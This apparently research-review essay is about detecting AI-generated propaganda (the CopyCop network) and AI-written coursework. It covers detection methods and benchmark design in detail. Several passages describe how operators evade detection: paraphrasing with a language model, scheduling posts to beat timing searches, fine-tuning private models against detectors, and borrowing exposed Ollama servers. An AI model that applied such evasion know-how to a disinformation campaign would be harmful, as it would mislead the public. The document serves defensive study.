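*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examines French articles from CopyCop, the network that Insikt Group had linked to uncensored Llama 3 models. Its collection, PROPAGIA, contains 2,646 articles from 84 websites. The articles date from December 2024 to December 2025 and average about 250 tokens. The paper compares them with 2,385 human-written press articles on similar subjects, supplied by the French publisher SIPA Ouest-France.

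They had an open-weight Qwen model search every article for traces of its own production. It found leaked instructions or similar traces on 50 of the 84 sites, in 238 articles altogether:

- In 115 articles, the generator had commented on its task or its source, for example by noting that the original did not mention Macron.
- In 81 articles, mostly on one site, it had adopted a role, such as an expert with more than 30 years of experience.
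- In 42 articles, English words or passages had slipped into the French.

One article opened with the generator's report on ten instructions, which included rewriting the source in French, removing the names of other media, condemning Macron and Zelensky, and writing positively about Putin. That report is better evidence than any detector score because it shows both what the operators wanted and how they produced the text. Some of the other traces are weaker. One English example invited readers to subscribe to new posts by email, a line the website's software could have added. The Qwen model's findings also weren't checked against human judgements, so the counts are approximate. A site with no leaked text may still have published generated articles and edited them more carefully.

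The CopyCop articles also reused more text. Nearly 10% of them shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the press articles, even after the researchers removed duplicates. Human propagandists copy each other too, so the reuse is stronger evidence of shared production than of a language model. The CopyCop articles were also vaguer and more negative than the press articles, and quoted sources about a third as often, but these traits are likewise stronger evidence of shared production. The shortage of quotations fits the leaked instruction to leave out other media, but a person could have followed that instruction too.

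### The rewriting test

Icard and colleagues then tried to identify the generator using RAIDAR, a method based on the idea that language models make fewer changes to machine text than to human text when asked to rewrite it. The method needs no access to the generator's probabilities. For each rewrite, it calculates

similarity = 1 − (number of character edits ÷ length of the longer text)

where the edits are the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. If an article has 1,500 characters and a slightly shorter rewrite differs from it by 600 edits, the similarity is 0.60.

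Seven models rewrote every article in both collections, using seven prompts such as "Polish this text in French". Three were the Llama 3 models that Insikt Group had named. If one of them had written the CopyCop articles, it should have changed those articles less than it changed the press articles. The other four models, which nobody suspected, served as a comparison.

| Rewriting model | Suspected | Articles it changed less |
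|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | CopyCop |
| Dolphin (Llama 3) | Yes | CopyCop |
| Lexi (Llama 3) | Yes | CopyCop |
| Mistral 7B | No | CopyCop, by the widest margin |
| Zephyr 7B (based on Mistral) | No | CopyCop |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | Press |
| Qwen2 7B | No | No significant difference |

The result is consistent with Llama 3, but Mistral fit best, so the test did not identify a single model family. CopyCop's operators may have used both during the year. The Llama and Mistral results may also reflect something other than who wrote the text. The two collections differ in political purpose, sourcing and style as well as authorship, and a rewriting model might change little in a vague article with few quotations, whoever wrote it. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison does not separate these differences.

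A stronger evaluation would apply the rewriting test to CopyCop-style articles of known origin. Researchers could generate them by giving the leaked instructions to Llama, Mistral and a closed model such as GPT, then check whether the test identifies the right model each time. Without this step, nobody knows what pattern GPT-written articles would produce.

The method also takes a lot of computing time. Rewriting about 5,000 articles seven times took an average of 95.5 hours per candidate model on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, testing one candidate on a million similar articles would take about 19,000 hours. Investigators could use the method on a few thousand texts they already suspect, but not to search a platform.

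### Personas that stay too consistent

Olejnik suggests looking at how an account behaves across conversations, an approach that might work no matter which model the operator uses. He gave four small models eight political personas, such as an aggressive and sarcastic far-right commenter. Each persona replied twice in each of 180 discussions from a Reddit debating forum, once to the original post and once to a comment arguing against it. This produced 11,520 replies, and none of the models refused.

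Another run of a language model then rated how well each reply matched its persona's style, tone and politics, with median ratings between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. The choice of persona affected the results much more than the choice of model. The personas also became more extreme in arguments. Among far-left and far-right personas, 42% to 64% of replies to the original post were strongly extreme, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 85% of replies to a counter-argument.

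Olejnik concludes that such steady behaviour could give automated accounts away. A person might soften in one conversation or lose interest in another, while the persona stays the same. The experiment had no human accounts for comparison, so it didn't test this. The judge was also one of the four models that had written the replies, and no person checked its ratings. Committed activists can repeat the same position for years, so a consistency detector could easily mistake them for bots. An operator could also instruct a persona to vary its mood.

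Consistency might work better as a reason to investigate further. Olejnik proposes that investigators check whether an account remembers its own biography across conversations, or ask it the same question in several ways. These checks take human time and alert the operator, so they suit a short list of suspects.

### Looking for accounts that work together

Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues recommended searching for coordinated activity instead of machine text. Such searches look for accounts that share wording, links or timing, and don't require assumptions about what generated the posts. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how well these searches work when a language model writes the posts. They added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to real Telegram data from 195 channels, most of which covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. An open-weight Qwen model wrote the campaigns'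 posts, including ten ordinary ones per channel per day as cover.

They scored each pair of channels with

*w* = *c* ÷ √(*n*₁ × *n*₂)

where *c* is the number of matching pairs of posts and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of original posts in the two channels. The division matters because busy news channels match often by chance. Two campaign channels with 200 posts each and 50 matches score 0.25, while two news channels with 5,000 posts each and 300 matches score 0.06.

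A search for identical text found every campaign that copied and pasted its message, but did no better than chance when each channel paraphrased it. A search for posts made within the same two minutes had an AUROC of at least 0.95 against synchronised campaigns, but only about 0.5 when the channels spread their posts over six hours. A competent operator can evade both searches by paraphrasing with a language model and scheduling posts with a simple program.

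Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. It separated the campaign channels perfectly whenever each channel posted the message four times a day, even if half wrote in Russian and half in English. Campaigns that posted a vague message only once a day were harder to detect. AUROC was still 0.87 to 0.94, but an analyst checking the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel.

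A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the hardest quiet campaign also flagged 17% of ordinary channels. These errors fell mainly on particular communities. The threshold flagged about 30% of alternative-geopolitics channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies naturally resemble each other. The problem may grow as more ordinary users write with chatbots. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced the real channels with simulated ones written by a language model, these were so alike that the method failed even on loud campaigns.

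### AI text, false claims and coordination

One objection to using AI detectors here is that a post written by AI isn't necessarily false or part of a campaign. A refugee may use a chatbot to write in a new language, and a charity may use one to draft a truthful appeal. The people behind CopyCop probably invented its most damaging stories themselves and used the model mainly for filler. Even a perfect detector of AI text would flag the refugee's post and the charity's appeal but miss those stories.

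If people unconnected to any campaign used chatbots for 5% of their posts in the million-post example, even a perfect detector of AI text would flag 49,950 of their posts along with the campaign's 1,000. About 98% of the flagged posts would then come from people outside the campaign. Account scoring wouldn't solve this, because someone who writes every post with ChatGPT gets the same high score as a bot.

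Finding false claims is a separate task. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, asked ten people to judge whether news items were factual, without asking who or what had written them. The participants recognised 41% of the false items written by people and 24% of the false items that ChatGPT had rewritten to sound more serious and convincing. Even if they had known that a model had polished the text, they would have needed to check the claim against other sources to learn whether it was true.

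The objection is decisive against removing posts because a detector flags them, but weaker against using the detector's score as one clue to who controls a group of accounts. If 50 accounts are presented as those of unconnected local voters, signs that one automated system writes for all of them are evidence against that claim, even if every post is true. Dawkins and colleagues also treat AI detection as one piece of evidence in a broader assessment.

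### Combining the evidence

A practical search should assume that the generator is unknown and may be private. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Score accounts and sites as a whole.** The median CopyCop site in PROPAGIA had 25 articles, enough to combine many weak scores. The detectors should cover the relevant languages, and their training text should come from open and closed models at varied settings. Thresholds should come from whole human accounts, with separate error rates for each language and political community.
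2. **Search for leaks and reused text.** Leaked instructions are cheap to look for and hard to explain innocently. Shared sentences and close matches in meaning can connect accounts that never link to each other.
3. **Compare timing and infrastructure.** Platforms can see login records and devices. Outside investigators can look for shared servers, domain registrations and site templates. Changing the language model hides none of these.
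4. **Have a person review the group before acting.** Trokhymovych and colleagues say that their detector should not ban accounts automatically, and the same should apply to a combined score.

In the earlier example, one account in 1,000 belongs to the campaign, so the starting odds are 1 to 999. Suppose a high text score is 20 times as common among campaign accounts as among others, close matches in meaning with a small group are 25 times as common, and a shared server is 40 times as common. An account with only the high text score has odds of about 1 to 50 of belonging to the campaign. Adding the matches raises the odds to 1 to 2, and adding the server raises them to 20 to 1. The ratios are invented, and the calculation again assumes that the clues are independent. But the text score and the matches both come from the account's writing, so a channel that reposts agency news could easily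 trigger both. The server adds more evidence than the matches because it has little to do with writing style.

Once investigators have confirmed some of the accounts, they can train a detector on that campaign's own posts. In the test by Dawkins and colleagues, such detectors classified 72% to 86% of tweets correctly even when the text generator had been fine-tuned, and scoring whole accounts should be more accurate. The detector would still make too many errors to search an entire platform, but it could help investigators decide which other accounts in the suspected network to examine first.

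## Choosing models and texts for a benchmark

A benchmark for detectors is a collection of texts known to be written by humans or machines. Schools and platforms use benchmark scores to choose a detector, but those scores depend on which models generated the machine texts and in what proportions. The best detector for coursework may therefore not be the best one for misinformation campaigns, even if the testing was done correctly.

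### How the mix of generators picks the winner

Suppose two detectors have thresholds that wrongly flag the same share of human texts. The overall true positive rate of each, also called its recall, is

*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ × TPRᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the share of machine texts that come from generator *i*, and TPRᵢ is the share of that generator's texts that the detector catches. In this invented case, detector A is better on text from hosted chatbots and detector B is better on text from self-hosted models.

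| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hosted text caught | 95% | 80% |
| Self-hosted text caught | 60% | 85% |
| Overall, if 95% of the text is hosted | 93.25% | 80.25% |
| Overall, if 40% of the text is hosted | 74% | 83% |

The two detectors tie when the hosted share *h* satisfies

95*h* + 60(1 − *h*) = 80*h* + 85(1 − *h*)

which gives *h* = 62.5%. At that point both catch about 82% of machine text.

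An American school should choose detector A because nearly all the student use recorded in surveys involves hosted models. A platform looking for misinformation campaigns can't choose on the same basis, because nobody knows what share of operations run their own models. Whatever the mix of hosted and self-run models, B will catch between 80% and 85% of the generated text, while A could catch anywhere from 60% to 95%, depending on the mix.

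A benchmark for campaigns should therefore report results for each generator separately, along with each detector's worst result and the hosted share at which the leading detectors tie. Because they tie at 62.5%, the platform only has to judge whether the hosted share is above or below that figure, which is easier than estimating the share exactly. For the worst result, the benchmark should count only sampling settings that produce usable text.

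A benchmark's pooled score depends on how much of its text comes from closed models and how much from open ones, and that mix is often unintentional. RAID includes five closed models and six open ones, but it ran each open model at twice as many settings, so closed models wrote only about 29% of its machine-generated text, not counting versions altered to evade detection.

### A real change of ranking

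*Beyond Easy Wins* introduced the SHIELD benchmark, in which seven open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters rephrased human texts in seven styles, from Amazon reviews to scientific abstracts. Which of two zero-shot detectors did better on the rephrased text depended on the model that wrote it. The table shows ordinary AUROC and a weighted version proposed in the paper.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B, weighted | Qwen 7B, AUROC | Qwen 7B, weighted |
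|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Binoculars | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.352 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.946 | 0.803 | 0.917 | 0.762 |

Binoculars had a slightly higher AUROC than Fast-DetectGPT on text from Llama, but a much lower one on text from Qwen. If the human texts stay the same, the AUROC for a mixture of generators is the average of the AUROCs for each generator, weighted by its share of the mixture. Binoculars would therefore have the higher AUROC only if Llama wrote more than about 89% of the mixture. Both generators are open-weight, so even a benchmark limited to self-hosted models has to report results for each generator separately.

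By weighted AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT was better on both. Ordinary AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including rates of 50% that nobody would accept. The weighted version averages the true positive rate with weights that fall as the false positive rate *t* rises:

weight at *t* ∝ 2^(−*t* / 0.05)

A false positive rate of 5% gets half the weight of a rate of zero, and 10% gets a quarter. This is an improvement, but only about 7% of the total weight is on rates below 0.5%, the strict cap that Jabarian and Imas tested. A school with that cap should check how much machine text a detector catches at that rate.

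SHIELD also measures how stable a detector is across conditions, such as writing styles. For each condition, it finds the threshold with the largest gap between the true and false positive rates and records the false positive rate there. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the recorded rates, the stability score is 2^(−*σ* / 0.1), so a standard deviation of 10 percentage points gives 0.5. The final score is the stability score multiplied by the average weighted AUROC. For Fast-DetectGPT on Qwen this is 0.762 × 0.812 ≈ 0.62, and for Binoculars 0.352 × 0.425 ≈ 0.15.

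Multiplying accuracy by stability prevents a detector from making up for poor stability with high accuracy. But a detector with 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for stability gets the same score as one with 0.5 and 0.8, even though the two would fail in different ways. The stability score also uses a different threshold for each condition. A school or platform has to choose one in advance, so it would learn more from the false positive rate on each kind of human text at a single threshold.

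### OpenTuringBench

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) built *OpenTuringBench*, a benchmark of 543,091 texts, using only open-weight models. They took 41,426 *HuffPost* articles from 2012 to 2022 and had seven models write an article for each headline. The models were chat or instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Mistral, NeuralChat, Phi-3 and SOLAR, with 3.8 to 10.7 billion parameters. They ran at a temperature of 0.01, so they nearly always produced the most likely next word.

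The benchmark has seven tasks. In each, a detector has to tell human from machine text, and in a separate attribution test it has to identify which model wrote the text. The table gives the share of machine text that each of two detectors caught. One uses only the text's average log-probability under GPT-2, with a cutoff learned from the training articles. The other, LM Detector, is a small text-analysis model trained on the same articles. The last column gives the attribution score of La Cava and Tagarelli's detector, where 1 is perfect.

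| Task | Caught by log-probability | Caught by LM Detector | Attribution score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. New articles from the same models | 98.9% | 99.9% | 0.997 |
| 2. Temperature of 0.7 | 90.5% | 99.9% | 0.983 |
| 2. Temperature of 1.0 | 34.2% | 98.0% | 0.838 |
| 3. Versions of Llama and Qwen with about 70 billion parameters | 98.9% | 99.9% | 0.995 |
| 4. Models rewrite their own articles | 91.7% | 99.5% | 0.871 |
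| 5. Models revise human articles | 30.3% | 12.7% | 0.286 |
| 5. Models continue human articles | 46.1% | 1.1% | 0.148 |
| 6. Essays instead of news | 98.5% | 97.6% | 0.510 |
| 7. A model absent from training | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.663 |

LM Detector was better or equal on most tasks but far worse on mixed human and machine writing. It had learned to recognise articles written entirely by a model, and detected almost none of those that a person had started. The choice of texts can therefore change the ranking as much as the choice of generators. Larger models made almost no difference, so an operator able to run one would not necessarily be harder to detect.

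La Cava and Tagarelli describe telling human from machine text as apparently easy, because F1 was usually above 0.9. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

But seven-eighths of the articles in the first task are machine-written, so a detector that flagged every article would already score 0.93. The false positive rate doesn't appear in the results, but it follows from them:

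FPR = recall × (machine texts ÷ human texts) × (1 ÷ precision − 1)

The log-probability detector had a precision of 0.973 and a recall of 0.989, so it wrongly flagged about 19% of human articles (0.989 × 7 × 0.0277), despite an F1 of 0.98. Another detector, which measures the uncertainty in GPT-2's prediction of each next word, had an F1 of 0.94 and wrongly flagged about 94% of human articles. LM Detector wrongly flagged about 1% or less.

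The last two tasks are weaker tests than they seem. The essay task contains no human essays, so it can't measure how many students a detector would wrongly flag. The unseen model is Yi-1.5-9B, which uses Llama's architecture, and La Cava and Tagarelli expected detectors to misclassify it as Llama. A closed chatbot or a privately retrained model could be much harder to recognise.

OpenTuringBench is more relevant to fake news sites than to coursework. Its models include an 8-billion-parameter Llama close to the one CopyCop probably used. But it has no uncensored or privately retrained models, all its texts are in English, and its models wrote from headlines, whereas CopyCop and LKM rewrote existing articles. For coursework, it lacks both human essays and the chatbots most students use.

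### Why researchers choose open models

La Cava and Tagarelli give several reasons for using open models. They consider openness an ethical duty of researchers, and point out that earlier detection work concentrated on closed models. Open models have also become competitive and numerous, with more than 170,000 text generators on Hugging Face by early 2025. People can run them without sending data to the developer, which makes it easier to produce unlimited machine text. They also argue that the variety of open models makes their text harder to attribute. These are good reasons to study open models, but they aren't evidence of which models students or propagandists use.

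Other benchmarks use open models for practical reasons. *ARB* (2026) uses four open-model families so that others can reproduce the work, and warns against generalising its results to proprietary systems without more testing. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) is presented as comprehensive, but its test on unseen generators uses five open models with at most 13 billion parameters each. SHIELD left out ChatGPT and Claude because of its budget.

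Reproducibility is a weaker reason to leave out closed models than it may seem, because researchers can keep the texts a model wrote and test future detectors on them even if the company withdraws it. They need the model only to produce more text or to read its probabilities. Cost is an obstacle for a benchmark as large as SHIELD, which has 612,500 machine texts. Generating that many would cost about $9,200, assuming 1,000 tokens per text and the earlier example's price of $15 per million tokens. But 1,000 texts from each of ten closed models would cost about $150, which most research groups could afford.

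### Texts that match real tasks

In many benchmarks, a model writes an article from a title. Students and operators often give it much more, such as lecture notes, half an essay or a news story to rewrite. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on text from four tasks that Wikipedia editors might give a model: writing an opening paragraph from sources, continuing a human paragraph, summarising an article, and making biased wording neutral. Six models produced 152,910 texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are closed, while DeepSeek, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B have open weights.

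Four existing detectors each classified at least 92% of texts correctly when tested on English articles that GPT-4o wrote from only a title. On the editing tasks, their accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%, where guessing would give about 50%. Binoculars fell from 97% to at most 58%. GPT-4o was the generator throughout, so a benchmark with the right models can still give misleading results if it uses the wrong prompts.

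The neutral-wording task somewhat exaggerates how badly detectors perform. Its prompt told the model to change as little as possible, so much of the "machine" text was still the editor's. A detector that labels such a sentence human-written may be right under many policies. Existing detectors also did badly on the opening paragraphs and summaries, which don't have this problem.

Quaremba and colleagues also trained detectors on each kind of text. In English, a detector trained on opening paragraphs and summaries was 91% accurate on new examples and 93% accurate on generic Wikipedia articles. One trained on generic articles was 100% accurate on those but only 50% accurate on the editing tasks. It relied heavily on superficial features such as the symbols that mark headings. The pattern was weaker in Vietnamese, where the detector trained on generic articles reached 76% on the editing tasks.

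Detectors trained on one editing task often didn't generalize to the others. In English, a detector trained only on paragraph continuations did no better than chance on the other three tasks. A benchmark for coursework therefore needs summaries, continuations and essays written from notes, while one for misinformation campaigns needs news stories that a model has rewritten with a political slant.

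### What counts as AI text

Most benchmarks create mixed texts by having a model edit a finished human text. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues instead recorded people as they wrote with a model. Their benchmark, AITDNA, contains 362 texts by 99 people, averaging 459 words. Participants could ask a model to continue their text or revise a passage, and the software logged each prompt and edit. Participants wrote 95 of the texts without AI. For the rest, the software randomly assigned GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen 2.5 7B or DeepSeek-V3.2, at a temperature of 0 or 1.

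Researchers can use the logs to label the same text under different definitions of AI writing. The table shows the F1 scores and false positive rates of GPTZero and Pangram under four of these definitions.

| What counts as AI text | GPTZero, F1 / FPR | Pangram, F1 / FPR |
|---|---:|---:|
| A document with at least half its tokens from a model | 0.91 / 12% | 0.93 / 16% |
| A sentence with at least half its tokens from a model | 0.87 / 18% | 0.85 / 34% |
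| An AI sentence that answers the assignment directly or adds a key idea | 0.45 / 50% | 0.44 / 56% |
| An AI sentence from a request for more than polishing | 0.26 / 54% | 0.25 / 60% |

These false positive rates are much higher than the earlier ones for commercial detectors, but they don't measure false accusations against people who wrote alone. Under the first definition, a document that is 40% AI text counts as human, and Dycke and colleagues treated a verdict of "mixed" as a verdict of "AI". Under the last, a sentence that a model merely polished also counts as human. It's often impossible to tell from the finished sentence what the writer asked for, so no detector that sees only the essay can apply such a rule reliably.

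At document level, five of the eight open detectors wrongly flagged every human document, and most had an F1 of 0.74, the same as if they had flagged everything. Some could still rank documents fairly well. Log-Rank, a simple zero-shot method, had an AUROC of 0.83, so its threshold was the main problem. But its AUROC was only 0.48 on Mixset, an older collection of human texts that models had revised. No open detector was best on all six collections in the comparison.

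Dycke and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop detectors for specific uses. They consider whole-document labels suitable for finding AI-generated propaganda or bot networks, while many university rules require a more detailed label. AITDNA is too small to train detectors, and its writers worked under artificial conditions, with ten minutes per text and no ordinary chat window. Its main results also pool all five models. The three open-weight models probably produced about 60% of the AI-generated text, which is far from the mix an American school receives.

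### Which open models people run

A benchmark for campaigns has to include self-hosted models, but there are thousands to choose from. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* offers some evidence about which ones people run. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the search company Censys found 175,108 public servers in 130 countries running Ollama, the program that appeared in footage of CopyCop's system. Ollama accepts requests only from its own machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

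Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma 2, and the order was the same whether the researchers counted servers, observations or days online. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. Of the compression formats they observed, 72% used four bits per parameter and 19% used sixteen. *ARB* loaded all its models at sixteen bits. It is unclear how much compression affects detection, so a benchmark should include four-bit and sixteen-bit versions of a few models and compare them.

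The scan provides much less information about propagandists. Most people who run a model locally never expose it to the internet, and a careful operator has good reason not to. The average server offered three or four models, some of which may have gone unused, and the scan does not show what people used the models for. At least 201 servers had instructions designed to remove safeguards, but an uncensored model needs no such instructions. The scan also did not cover servers that used other software.

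Even the number of servers is uncertain. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) reports that Cisco Talos found 1,139 in September 2025 and that the same search found over 25,000 in April 2026, partly because the search engine had improved. *Ollama Drama* (Censys, 2025) counted about 10,600 in September 2025, of which 1,500 answered a test prompt. The SentinelLABS total is far higher, partly because it includes every server seen over 293 days, 36% of which appeared only once. The ranking of model families is more reliable than any of these totals.

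Propagandists could also use exposed servers instead of paying a provider or running their own machines. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can send requests to someone else's server while the owner pays for the electricity. Propagandists who did this would be using whatever models the owner had installed, which is another reason to include the common model families in a campaign benchmark.

### The case for one general benchmark

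A single benchmark for cheating and misinformation would be cheaper to maintain and would let everyone compare detectors on the same texts. The models used for the two also overlap. LKM wrote its fake news with Claude, and many Chinese students probably use open-weight models. A benchmark based on today's habits could become outdated if students or propagandists changed models. TSM-Bench's results also suggest that detectors benefit from training on varied text.

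These are good reasons to share machine texts, but not to publish one overall score. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) pooled 32,000 texts, split equally among scientific papers, stories, news and reviews. The best detector had an overall AUROC of 0.74, but performance varied substantially across the four kinds of text. A school can't tell from the overall figure how well the detector would handle essays.

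A benchmark for coursework cheating needs different human texts from one for misinformation campaigns, and a platform has to judge whole accounts rather than single essays. The best arrangement is two separate tests, although the same detector could do best on both. The tests would draw on a shared collection that records the model, settings and full prompt used to generate each machine text.

### Two specifications

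| | Coursework | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | Current models behind the free and paid chatbots that local students use, including open-weight ones; popular rewriting tools; one small local model | Closed hosted models; Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, with uncensored versions; at least 20 privately fine-tuned models |
| Settings | The apps' own defaults, with search and file upload; prompts from a bare task to a full set of notes and old essays | Several temperatures and repetition penalties; 4-bit and 16-bit versions; prompts for slanted rewrites and personas; paraphrasing by a second model |
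| Human texts | 10,000 unaided essays from before November 2022, at least 600 of them from each group of writers; newer essays written under supervision | 30,000 accounts from before ChatGPT, including activists and channels that repost news; articles from real local news sites |
| Lengths | 300 to 2,000 words, with separate results for single pages | Posts of 10 to 60 words, in sets of 20 and 200 per account; articles of 200 to 600 words, in sets of 25 per site |
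| Languages | Every language of assessment, with separate results for native and non-native writers | At least English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Persian, Arabic and Chinese, each with its own results |
| Label | Gehring and Paaßen's eight levels of help, supported by writing logs where possible | Two labels: whether a model wrote the text, and whether the account belongs to a campaign |
| Metric | Share of each generator's text caught at a 0.5% false positive rate, and the highest false positive rate for any group | Share of each generator's accounts caught when at most 1 in 10,000 human accounts gets a flag; the worst result; tie points |
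| Refresh | Every term and after each major model release | Every six months and after each newly exposed campaign; old models stay in |

In both tests, the threshold should come from one set of human texts and the results from another, so that the results are not best-case figures.

About 1,000 texts per generator should be enough for coursework. If a detector catches 80% of them, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to separate detectors A and B easily but too large to rank two detectors that are one point apart. If the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the 10,000 human essays, or 50 essays, chance could plausibly move that count to anywhere between 36 and 64. Schools can count the grammar-corrected essays as acceptable or as violations, depending on whether they allow such correction.

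The coursework test needs more frequent updates because hosted chatbots change often and research tends to lag behind them. The January 2026 detector paper *DP-MGTD* tested its method on five generators, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. A school needs results for the chatbots its students can use this term. A campaign benchmark should keep Llama 3 as long as operators may be running it.

The campaign test needs two labels, one for AI text and one for campaign accounts, so that it can include harmless accounts that publish AI text and campaign accounts whose owners write their own posts. The articles in PROPAGIA can serve as a separate check on real campaign text, but they can't provide exact detection rates because people may have written some of them.

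The privately fine-tuned models matter most in the campaign test. Dawkins and colleagues paid at most $26 for each of theirs, so 20 would cost no more than about $520. The organisers should keep these models and their texts secret and run the detectors themselves. If they published everything, developers could train on the test texts, and operators could adjust their own models until the leading detectors missed their output.
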